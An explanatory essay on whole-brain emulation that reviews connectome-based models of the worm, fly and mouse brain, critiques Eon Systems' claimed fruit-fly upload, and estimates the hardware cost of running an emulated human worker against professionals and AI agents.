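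Ila Fiete's group at MIT tried something similar with the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. A small bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and stays in place when the fly is still. In theory this requires precise wiring, but the real wiring is irregular. *From Synapses to Dynamics* reports that the group estimated the missing properties for each type of cell instead of each neuron, and that the resulting network tracked heading accurately.

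Assigning values by cell type greatly reduces the number of unknowns. If a brain had 5,000 types of neuron and each type needed 20 numbers, a modeller would have to find only 100,000 values. Molecular labels could identify each neuron's type. But learning may change how excitable individual neurons are, as well as changing their synapses. If some memories depend on the resulting differences in excitability, giving every neuron of a type the same values would erase those memories.

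Both groups also relied on knowing what their circuit does. As Fiete told the McGovern Institute, neuroscientists lack that knowledge for most of the brain. As a partial remedy, *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) proposes using a language model to guess the function of each type of fly neuron from its connections and the known functions of other types. Even correct guesses might not determine the missing values. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, notes that Lappalainen's method produced two groups of models that differed in which direction of motion excites one type of neuron, yet did the task almost equally well. Without recordings, a modeller could not tell which group was right.

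Recordings from a few neurons might make up for much of what a wiring map leaves out, though. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar gave two artificial networks the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. When they trained one network to perform the other's task, its internal activity often still differed from the other's. Also fitting it to recordings from a small subset of the other's neurons was enough to correct the activity of the remaining neurons. This is encouraging for human brains, where doctors can record only a small sample of neurons. However, both networks obeyed the same kind of equations, whereas a real brain may contain mechanisms that the model lacks.

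Liu's tests show how a missing mechanism can go unnoticed. Modellers often adjust a circuit's unknown properties until the real wiring works, then test shuffled wiring with the same settings, which favours the real wiring. Liu also tuned each wiring separately and, where measurements existed, used only settings that matched them. Some conclusions still held, such as the finding that keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning every time in a model of the fly's learning centre.

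Other conclusions reversed. The real wiring from the learning centre's main cells to its output neurons scored 9 percentage points higher on a memory test than one kind of shuffled wiring, even when Liu tuned each separately, but 9 points lower with realistic settings. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging studies imply a share of about 44 percent, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Since flies can learn, the model must be missing something.

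*FlyHack* (2026), a set of tests of the fly motion model, also found that conclusions about how the circuit works depended on which trained version of the model researchers examined. It concludes that a connectome makes rival explanations specific enough to test but does not single out one mechanism. Being able to test explanations is a good reason to make maps, but an emulation of a person would have to get the mechanism right.

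### How to find out how much detail is enough

Deng proposes supplementing the worm's wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's neural activity as it behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy for worms, flies and larval zebrafish. Researchers would collect wiring, molecular data and activity from the same individuals, and also stimulate neurons to see what effect each one has. They could then find out which details a model must include before anyone paid for the same work on a mammal.

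The most informative version would test memory. Researchers could train ten worms to approach an odour and ten to avoid it, record their neural activity during other tasks, and then scan them. Modellers who did not know how each worm had been trained would build an emulation of each and expose it to the odour. If 16 or more of the 20 emulations behaved like their originals, the chance of doing so well by guessing would be about 0.6 percent.

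The modellers could then replace one kind of measurement at a time, such as each worm's receptor levels, with the species average. If the emulations still remembered, that memory did not depend on individual differences in receptor levels. To test the learning rules, the modellers could train the emulations further and compare them with living worms given the same training. They could not compare an emulation with its original worm, because the scan would have killed the worm.

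At \$100 a neuron, the recent price for larval zebrafish, mapping 20 worms would cost about \$600,000 and mapping 20 flies about \$280 million, not counting recordings or extra labels. Worms are the obvious place to start, although their tough outer layer makes it hard to get molecular labels into the tissue. But success in worms wouldn't show that the same level of detail is enough for a brain that relies on spikes, so researchers would have to repeat the test in flies or fish before drawing conclusions about mammals.

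## What computer models of worm, fly and mouse brains have shown

Nobody has yet trained an animal, scanned its brain and shown that a computer model of that brain retained what the animal learned. So far, researchers have used models to answer easier questions, such as which neurons make a fly stick out its mouthparts. Some models control virtual bodies that crawl or walk convincingly, and in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Judging such a claim requires knowing how much of the behaviour comes from the animal's wiring and how much from the software around it.

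### The worm

The adult hermaphrodite *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. OpenWorm, an international collaboration, set out to build a virtual worm whose behaviour would emerge from its physiology. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe software that joins a model of the neurons to a model of the worm's soft body moving through fluid. In an overview, Sarma and colleagues (2018) hoped that biologists would use the virtual worm for experiments, such as deleting synaptic connections to see what happened.

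Progress has been slow, partly for lack of data. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, biologists have recorded and stimulated neurons throughout the worm's nervous system, but the datasets are too small to support a model of the whole worm. They also come from different worms, which makes it hard to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity.

The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes BAAIWorm, a more recent model that appeared in December 2024. Each neuron has several compartments, with synapses and gap junctions along its branches. Ma's team, at Peking University, adjusted the strength and timing of the connections until the neurons' electrical behaviour matched measurements from real worms. The virtual body has 96 muscles and moves through a three-dimensional fluid.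 The concentration of food around the worm affects its neurons, the neurons contract its muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration it senses next. When the team altered the synaptic connections, the virtual worm moved differently.

BAAIWorm moves but does not learn, whereas a living worm can learn to avoid an odour. The team tuned the model to match electrical measurements, so that match is weaker evidence than it sounds.

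### The fly's brain

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of about 127,000 neurons, built from an early version of the FlyWire consortium's map. The final 2024 map has 139,255 neurons.

Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Let $u_i$ be the voltage of neuron $i$ above its resting level, and $g_i$ the input it is receiving from its synapses. Then, with time in milliseconds,

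$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - u_i}{20}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{5}.$$

When another neuron fires, $g_i$ rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the synapses are excitatory, and falls by the same amount if they are inhibitory. Neuron $i$ fires when $u_i$ reaches 7 millivolts, and its voltage then resets. Solving the equations shows that a single spike arriving through $n$ excitatory synapses raises the voltage by at most about $0.043n$ millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if it receives signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment.

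Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier experiments and models, and used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide which synapses were inhibitory. The 0.275 was the only value they could adjust. By comparison, Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system, which covers 64 neuron types, has 734 adjustable values.

Shiu and colleagues first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. This activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 became active in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths.

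The researchers then compared the model with living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron, they modified flies so that light would activate only that type, and watched whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was correct for 95 percent of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been correct for 87 percent, because only 14 types extend the proboscis. A better measure is that the model identified 10 of those 14, with one false alarm.

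Some other predictions were more surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt among other things, attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was very strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would barely activate a neuron that triggers grooming, even though the group makes 78 synapses directly onto it. Imaging in living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the signal, which a biologist counting only direct connections would have missed.

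Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 types, 84 percent did.

The failures fit what a wiring map leaves out. The model's neurons are silent until something drives them, so activating an inhibitory neuron does nothing if its targets are already quiet. In a real brain, an inhibitory neuron can trigger feeding by quieting another inhibitory neuron, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model was wrong about a neuron type called Phantom. It was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model omits these, along with gap junctions, hunger and learning.

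### Below the neck

The 2024 map also stops at the neck. A fly's brain sends commands to the ventral nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn them into coordinated leg movements. Two newer maps include the cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, from a male fly. That map contains 125 million synaptic connections, according to Januszewski and Jain.

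The other map, of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that the strongest influences on a muscle or organ usually come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, thinks these local loops drive most actions and the central brain supervises them. Her team inferred this by simulating how signals spread through the wiring, so experiments still have to confirm it. If she is right, a model of the brain alone leaves out the circuits that directly drive most of a fly's actions.

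Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have simulated part of the missing circuitry. They tried many plausible sets of values for the properties the map leaves out, and most sets gave similar results, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. When the team activated the neurons descending from the brain one at a time in the simulation, most produced no rhythm, and a neuron called DNg100 produced the strongest one. Stimulating DNg100 in living flies makes them walk forward. The team did not train the model to walk, so the rhythm is good evidence about what the wiring does.

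### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Dots representing its neurons flicker beside it. On 8 March, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by the company's chief executive (Andregg, 2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal", and the claim reached millions of people.

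Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The company had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, in a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
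2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through its neurons.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as turning or grooming.
4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's engineers picked the output neurons by hand, relying on published experiments. DNa01 and DNa02 steer the simulated fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, aDN1 starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The engineers also decided how strongly each chosen neuron should affect the body, which Eon admits they did "somewhat arbitrarily". The simulated fly also has a version of Lappalainen's visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

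The leg movements come from NeuroMechFly's controllers, which had already been trained to walk by imitating recordings of real flies and which Eon modified only slightly. The brain model can trigger forward movement, but the controllers move the legs. Eon compares the model's output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the leg movements are the most lifelike part of the video, and the controllers that produce them, which correspond to the engine, were built without the fly's brain map.

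### What the 91 percent measured

Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain the figure. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (The Verge, 2026), Robert Hart, who studied animal behaviour for his master's degree, said he could not work out what it meant. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist who studies fly brains, told Hart that Eon's technical post had not explained it either.

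The figure most likely comes from Shiu's paper, which reports 91 percent. Eon's fly uses the brain model from that paper, and Philip Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. If that is the source, the figure measures how often a brain model without a body matched experiments on particular neurons. Nearly two thirds of those comparisons tested only whether activating one type of neuron extends the proboscis. The figure would not measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, turning or searching for food matches a real fly's, and Eon has not published a comparison that does.

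### The objections and Eon's reply

Bates said Eon had "under-delivered" and should have tested the virtual fly against data from real flies. He also pointed out that it does not fly. Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. Nayebi's criticism is slightly unfair, since the model has a predicted transmitter for every neuron and uses the number of synapses as a rough measure of connection strength. But both are estimates, and the model gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

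A more damaging objection, made in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gaits can turn even badly timed signals into convincing steps, which hides the brain model's mistakes. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. Choosing among four commands takes two bits of information, so a model that picks the right one when the fly touches sugar shows very little about the other 127,000 neurons.

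The brain model still has value despite this objection. Shuffling its connection strengths almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9, so the link between sugar and feeding in Eon's fly does come from the fly's wiring. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in 2024, using the brain model without a simulated body.

When Hart relayed the experts' criticism, Andregg stood by the claim. He conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, but said he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept", because an upload could have different levels. Preserving Hope replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon did anything to it, as would any model based on anatomical wiring. Shiu was more modest, telling The Transmitter in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer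 to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Andregg is right that fidelity comes in degrees, and Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation also depends on a chosen level of detail. But Eon announced an upload before it had a scale for measuring one. It says it is now drafting a framework. An upload is also supposed to carry over a particular individual, while Eon's fly combines one animal's brain wiring with a generic visual system, another animal's body and the recorded gaits of others. Andregg acknowledged that it cannot form long-term memories. Nobody has tested whether it has any memories from the fly whose brain was imaged.

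Some people close to the field still found the demonstration useful. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Sandberg, who advises Eon, as looking forward to seeing what works and what doesn't. Joining a brain model to a body exposes problems that neither has alone, such as deciding how much a given firing rate should turn the fly. Measurements from real flies could replace Eon's hand-picked values.

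### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A few weeks after the announcement, Brunton's group made a virtual fly walk using a worm's wiring. They had begun the project in December, and Brunton hurried to finish a preprint when Eon's video came out. *eLife* published a reviewed version, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), in August.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals in random mixtures into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections stayed fixed. A separate artificial network read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and controlled the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained only this artificial network, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. Movements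 that matched recordings of real flies scored higher.

The model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn nothing about either animal from the model.

This could work because the worm's neurons receive a scrambled record of where the fly's legs are and pass on a version of it, which the trained network can learn to turn into the next movement. The worm's wiring only needs to preserve enough information about the legs. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. This is plausible, but they did not run the experiment, even though one of their reviewers asked them to.

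The other reviewers suggested that a worm's wiring may be good at producing the kind of rhythm that walking needs, because worms swim and crawl by bending rhythmically. It might do much worse at finding a target by sight. The sphinx therefore shows that training can produce lifelike walking from the wrong brain, but not how many other behaviours are as easy to fake.

Nor is it a copy of Eon's method.

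| | Eon's virtual fly | Digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | A fly's brain | A worm's nervous system |
| Signals from the body | Activate neurons with a matching role | Reach sensory neurons in random mixtures |
| Signals to the body | A few neurons with known roles | The worm's motor neurons |
| Link to the legs | Commands set by hand, then controllers that could already walk | A network trained to produce fly movements |

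(The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon itself describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation.) But in both cases, the realistic gait comes from software trained on real flies.

Bayes' rule explains why such a gait is poor evidence. Before seeing any behaviour, suppose an observer gives some odds that a brain model is faithful. The behaviour should change those odds as follows:

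$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{unfaithful})}.$$

If training can make almost any network walk, a simulated fly is very likely to walk whether or not its brain model is accurate, so its walking is little evidence of accuracy. In Shiu's shuffling test, by contrast, sugar activated the motor neuron MN9 in all of the simulations with the real connection strengths and in 1 percent of those with shuffled ones. That ratio of about 100 is strong evidence that the real strengths matter, although only for feeding. The response of one motor neuron can therefore be better evidence about a brain model than the walking of a whole simulated fly.

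### Mouse and human brains

The most ambitious attempts to model mammal brains began long before anyone had a suitable map. The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in 2005. Four years later he said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, containing about 31,000 neurons. They could not trace the real connections, so they filled the space with typical neurons and used software to infer some 37 million synapses from places where the neurons' branches came close together. The model reproduced several activity patterns seen in laboratory experiments. But it had no eyes or muscles, so the team had few ways to test whether it would do for a rat what the real tissue does.

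In 2013 the European Union began funding Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, with an intended budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims. After an independent review, the project moved away from simulating a whole human brain and towards brain atlases, software and shared computing. It ended in 2023, having cost around €600 million. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

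One of the sphinx paper's reviewers calls Blue Brain a failure, and thinks it should make modellers doubt that adding biological detail will by itself deepen understanding. That judgement is harsh, since the project produced useful data and tools. But Markram's forecast was badly wrong, and faster computers would not have made it come true, because nobody had measured the connections he needed.

Recent models of mouse cortex have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons and wiring generated from statistics about which types of cell tend to connect. In 2025 the institute and Japanese collaborators used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its wiring also came from averages. The computer took around 32 seconds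 to calculate one second of activity.

The largest simulation, reported in 2024 by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, models the human brain with 86 billion simple spiking neurons. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and, at its slowest, took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. The group used MRI scans of a person to set the strength of connections between regions. The model reproduced slow changes in blood oxygen, which brain scanners use as an indirect sign of neural activity.

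This shows that computers can handle a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but the network is far from an emulation of the person who was scanned. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 556 per neuron, which is less than half of Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate for a real brain. MRI cannot show individual synapses, so the scans could not have shown which ones held a memory, and the group had to generate the connections between particular neurons.

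Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of communication between processors, rather than computing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains. They consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit. The Fudan network has about 675,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly model, but nobody could use it to predict the effect of stimulating one particular neuron in the brain of the person it models. The fly model is further along in making this kind of prediction.

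These limits make Eon's next goal look unrealistic. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. To base the emulation on a real wiring map, Eon would first need a map about 500 times larger than the biggest piece of mouse brain anyone has traced.

### Tests that would count

One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. They could have tested it against results that nobody had used to build or train it.

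One such test is to predict recordings of neural activity that the modellers have not seen. Larval zebrafish are good candidates because they are transparent. Teams can already compare predictions on ZAPBench, a public dataset of zebrafish activity, and Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and activity of a single fish. A high score would not be enough, because a program can often predict the next second of a recording by continuing recent trends. The wiring-based model should beat such programs over minutes. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that an emulation should show the right internal activity even when the animal is not performing a task.

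The results of interventions are harder to fake. Researchers can activate or silence a neuron in the animal, do the same in the model and compare the results, as Shiu and colleagues did. The sphinx would fail this test immediately because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly. Silencing neurons in pairs would make the test much stricter, because a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, far too many for a modeller to adjust the model to each in advance.

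Learning is a harder test still. None of the fly models described here could pass it, because their synapses do not change with experience.

The last kind of test puts the model in situations its builders did not plan for. A fly that loses a leg changes the way it walks. Researchers could remove a leg from the virtual body without retraining anything, and see whether the nerve cord's wiring produces the same new gait. They could also offer the fly food when it is hungry and again when it is full, or move a threatening shadow towards it while it is eating. These feeding tests would expose a model that is scripted to feed whenever there is sugar, because it would keep eating even when full or threatened.

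Tests of brain models need a control. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that modellers should ask whether a randomly connected brain could do the same thing. If a model with shuffled fly wiring or a model of a worm's brain can pass a test meant for a fly model, the test is too easy. Because flies of one species have much in common, an upload would also have to predict the scanned fly's behaviour better than it predicts the behaviour of that fly's siblings.

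## What running an emulated worker would cost, compared with people and AI

Even a perfectly accurate emulation would do little for the economy if running it cost more than hiring a person. In his FAQ on Cold Takes, Karnofsky guessed that existing computers were powerful enough to run a digital person. He noted that a \$10,000 machine could do a tenth of the arithmetic needed under one careful estimate, which implies about \$100,000 of hardware per mind. Other estimates imply thousands of times as much, partly because they are estimates of something different.

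### Why the estimates differ so widely

The estimate Karnofsky used is in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task as well as a human brain, given the right software. He considered how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's signalling, how much artificial systems need to do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and how much computing the brain's energy supply could physically support. His best guess was $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, though he found anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible and thought it unlikely that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed.

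Zanichelli and colleagues instead estimated the computation needed to solve particular equations for every neuron and synapse. Their more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover over seconds. Running it for a human brain would take about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, or 14,000 times Carlsmith's best guess.

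Both figures could be right. Carlsmith's could apply to software that thinks as well as a person but does not resemble anyone's brain. An engineer running a scan of a particular brain has to start from something like the larger figure, and may or may not find a way to reduce it.

Most of the gap comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. The detailed model has 170 trillion synapses, performs about eight operations on each, and repeats this 10,000 times a second:

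$$1.7\times10^{14} \times 8 \times 10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}.$$

But a typical synapse may receive only about one signal a second. If the computer did six operations whenever a signal arrived and nothing in between, the total would be

$$1.7\times10^{14} \times 6 \times 1 \approx 10^{15}.$$

(The six is chosen to reproduce Carlsmith's figure, but it is a reasonable number for a very simple synapse.)

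To convert these figures into money, suppose a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, costs \$2 an hour to rent and performs 67 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of Nvidia's H100 on ordinary arithmetic. The chip is much faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which suits AI models, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to benefit. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP/s, including three by Sandberg and Bostrom for the levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible.

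| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, best guess | $10^{15}$ | 15 | \$30 |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | $10^{17}$ | 1,500 | \$3,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed of the three | $10^{18}$ | 15,000 | \$30,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed model | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | 200,000 | \$400,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle level | $10^{22}$ | 150 million | \$300 million |
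| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed of the three | $10^{25}$ | 150 billion | \$300 billion |

A faithful emulation could cost more than the \$400,000. The detailed model leaves out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, and some neurons might need hundreds of compartments instead of five.

### Memory as the limit

The table counts only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store the state of every synapse and fetch it when needed. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take 9 million chips. Reusing data between reads would reduce that number, but probably not to 200,000.

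A 2026 memo on the usefulness of brain emulation works out a cheaper design, which needs about 20,000 chips and costs \$40,000 an hour. Its author had an AI model write most of the appendices that contain the arithmetic, so the results are rough. The main steps are easy enough to follow, though:

- The computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and calculates in one go how the synapse has changed since the last one. This cuts the arithmetic to about $3\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s, which some 5,000 chips could do, and greatly reduces the flow of data.
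- Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles what the computer must store about each synapse, to more than 5 petabytes in all.
- Storing many of the numbers with fewer digits brings this down to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so that takes about 44,000 chips.
- Deleting the weakest synapses reduces the number of chips to about 20,000.

The last step is the doubtful one. Twenty thousand chips hold 1.6 petabytes, so the design succeeds only if the emulation can work without more than half of the person's synapses. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and some of the deleted synapses might store memories. Keeping them all would cost nearly \$90,000 an hour.

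Memory limits also rule out the \$30 figure for an emulation that models each synapse. Fifteen chips hold 1.2 terabytes, or one bit for every 18 synapses in the brain. Carlsmith warns that his estimate leaves out memory. Anything that ran on 15 such chips would have to store what a person knows and remembers in a far more compact form.

### Why speed is limited

Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the memo's design, every chip has to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before the next step begins. The machine has 100 microseconds for each step at human speed, and 20 at five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds per step. Five times human speed is therefore just about possible, but ten times is not, because each step would have to finish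 in 10 microseconds.

More chips would speed up the calculations, but signals would still take time to cross the machine. At 100 times human speed, each simulation step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single trip through a fast computer network. At 1,000 times, which Hanson takes as typical for ems, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Even five times human speed is a projection. The Fudan University simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its simple neurons fired.

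These limits apply to present hardware. In a real brain, signals between distant regions take a millisecond or more, so chips that model distant regions could exchange signals less often than every step. Researchers at Heidelberg University have built analogue chips called BrainScaleS whose artificial neurons run about 1,000 times as fast as biological ones, although a current chip holds only 512 of them. Hanson's speeds don't break any law of physics, but nobody has built a machine that could run a whole brain that fast.

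Hanson also expects an em's cost to rise in proportion to its speed. But on GPUs, the first fivefold increase would be nearly free, because the memory requirement fixes the number of chips and much of their processing power would otherwise go unused. An hour of the emulation's own time would then cost \$8,000 instead of \$40,000. Higher speeds might not be available at any price. Karnofsky gives the example of a copy who meditates for years while the original waits only days, but at five times human speed, three years of meditation would take more than seven months and cost about \$210 million.

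### Compared with professionals and AI agents

A senior professional costs an employer roughly \$200 an hour. At \$40,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much, and one running five times as fast would cost 40 times as much for each hour of its own time. No emulation could earn enough to cover that cost, so emulations would not drive down wages. At Carlsmith's \$30 an hour, an emulation would cost less than a sixth as much as the professional, and Hanson's economy would at least be affordable.

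Hanson imagines ems who work 12 of every 24 hours they experience. If the computer also had to run them while they slept and rested, each working hour would cost twice as much as it would for an em who worked nonstop. The owner could avoid this by starting a new, rested copy every morning, but that copy would remember nothing of the previous day's work.

AI agents are cheaper still. A 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce), and leading models cost \$10 to \$30 per million tokens of output, so the text costs 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation needed three hours to write the same document, it would cost \$120,000, more than a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because an agent may use far more tokens on research and checking than on the final text. But even 10 million tokens would cost only \$100 to \$300.

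The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies, at \$200 an hour each. An emulation might be better than an AI agent at some jobs, since it should be able to do whatever the person it was copied from could do. But it would be worth hiring only if it were hundreds of times better, or if the job required that particular person.

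### How the cost could fall

Renting H100s is a wasteful way to get memory, so the price could probably fall substantially even without new technology. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for every synapse along with long-term plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at \$600 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about \$14,000 an hour, plus electricity and staff. Its chips might not communicate quickly enough to run a brain at human speed, but the comparison suggests that the price could fall below \$40,000.

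Further progress depends on memory, which has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only about 540 times as much memory. If the amount of memory a dollar buys kept growing at that pace, the cost would fall from \$14,000 an hour to \$200 in about 14 years. AI would get cheaper too, so an emulation that cost no more than a professional does today might still be uncompetitive with the AI available by then.

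Engineers have also built chips that imitate the brain's layout, keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and computing only when a neuron fires. The largest system of this kind that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that computing only when neurons fire saves less in dense networks where many fire at once, and that detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

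Simpler neuron models would reduce the computation but leave the synapses, which take up most of the memory. Each neuron in Shiu's fly model needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A human brain's worth of them would need at most about $3\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the five-compartment neurons need. The Fudan group fitted 47.8 trillion very simple synapses into 224 terabytes, or less than 5 bytes each. At that size, 170 trillion synapses would still occupy 10,000 H100s and cost \$20,000 an hour. Matching a professional at \$200 an hour would require fitting the brain into 100 chips, which allows less than half a bit per synapse.

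### Distilling an emulation

Engineers could avoid storing every synapse by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. AI developers already do this with large language models and call it distillation. The large model answers many questions, and a small model that costs much less to run is trained to give the same answers.

How well this would work on an emulation depends partly on how much the small network could learn from each hour of running the emulation. If a brain region has a clear boundary, engineers could record every signal that enters and leaves it, and train a replacement on billions of examples a day. If it doesn't, the network might have to learn from what the emulation says and does, which contains far less information.

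Copying the next few seconds of someone's behaviour is probably much easier than reproducing how their beliefs and habits would change over a year, which would require training data from years of the emulation's life. Running the emulation for one year at human speed would cost \$350 million on 20,000 H100s and would show only one of the many ways the person might develop.

That is a large bill, but the developer would pay it once. If 5,000 distilled copies each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would work 10 million hours in one year, and the \$350 million would add only \$35 to the cost of each hour. Hanson expects employers to want enormous numbers of copies of very few people, and distillation suits such an economy well. Distillation is the best argument that digital workers descended from human brains could become cheap, and Carlsmith's estimate gives some reason to hope that a much smaller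 network could do the same work.

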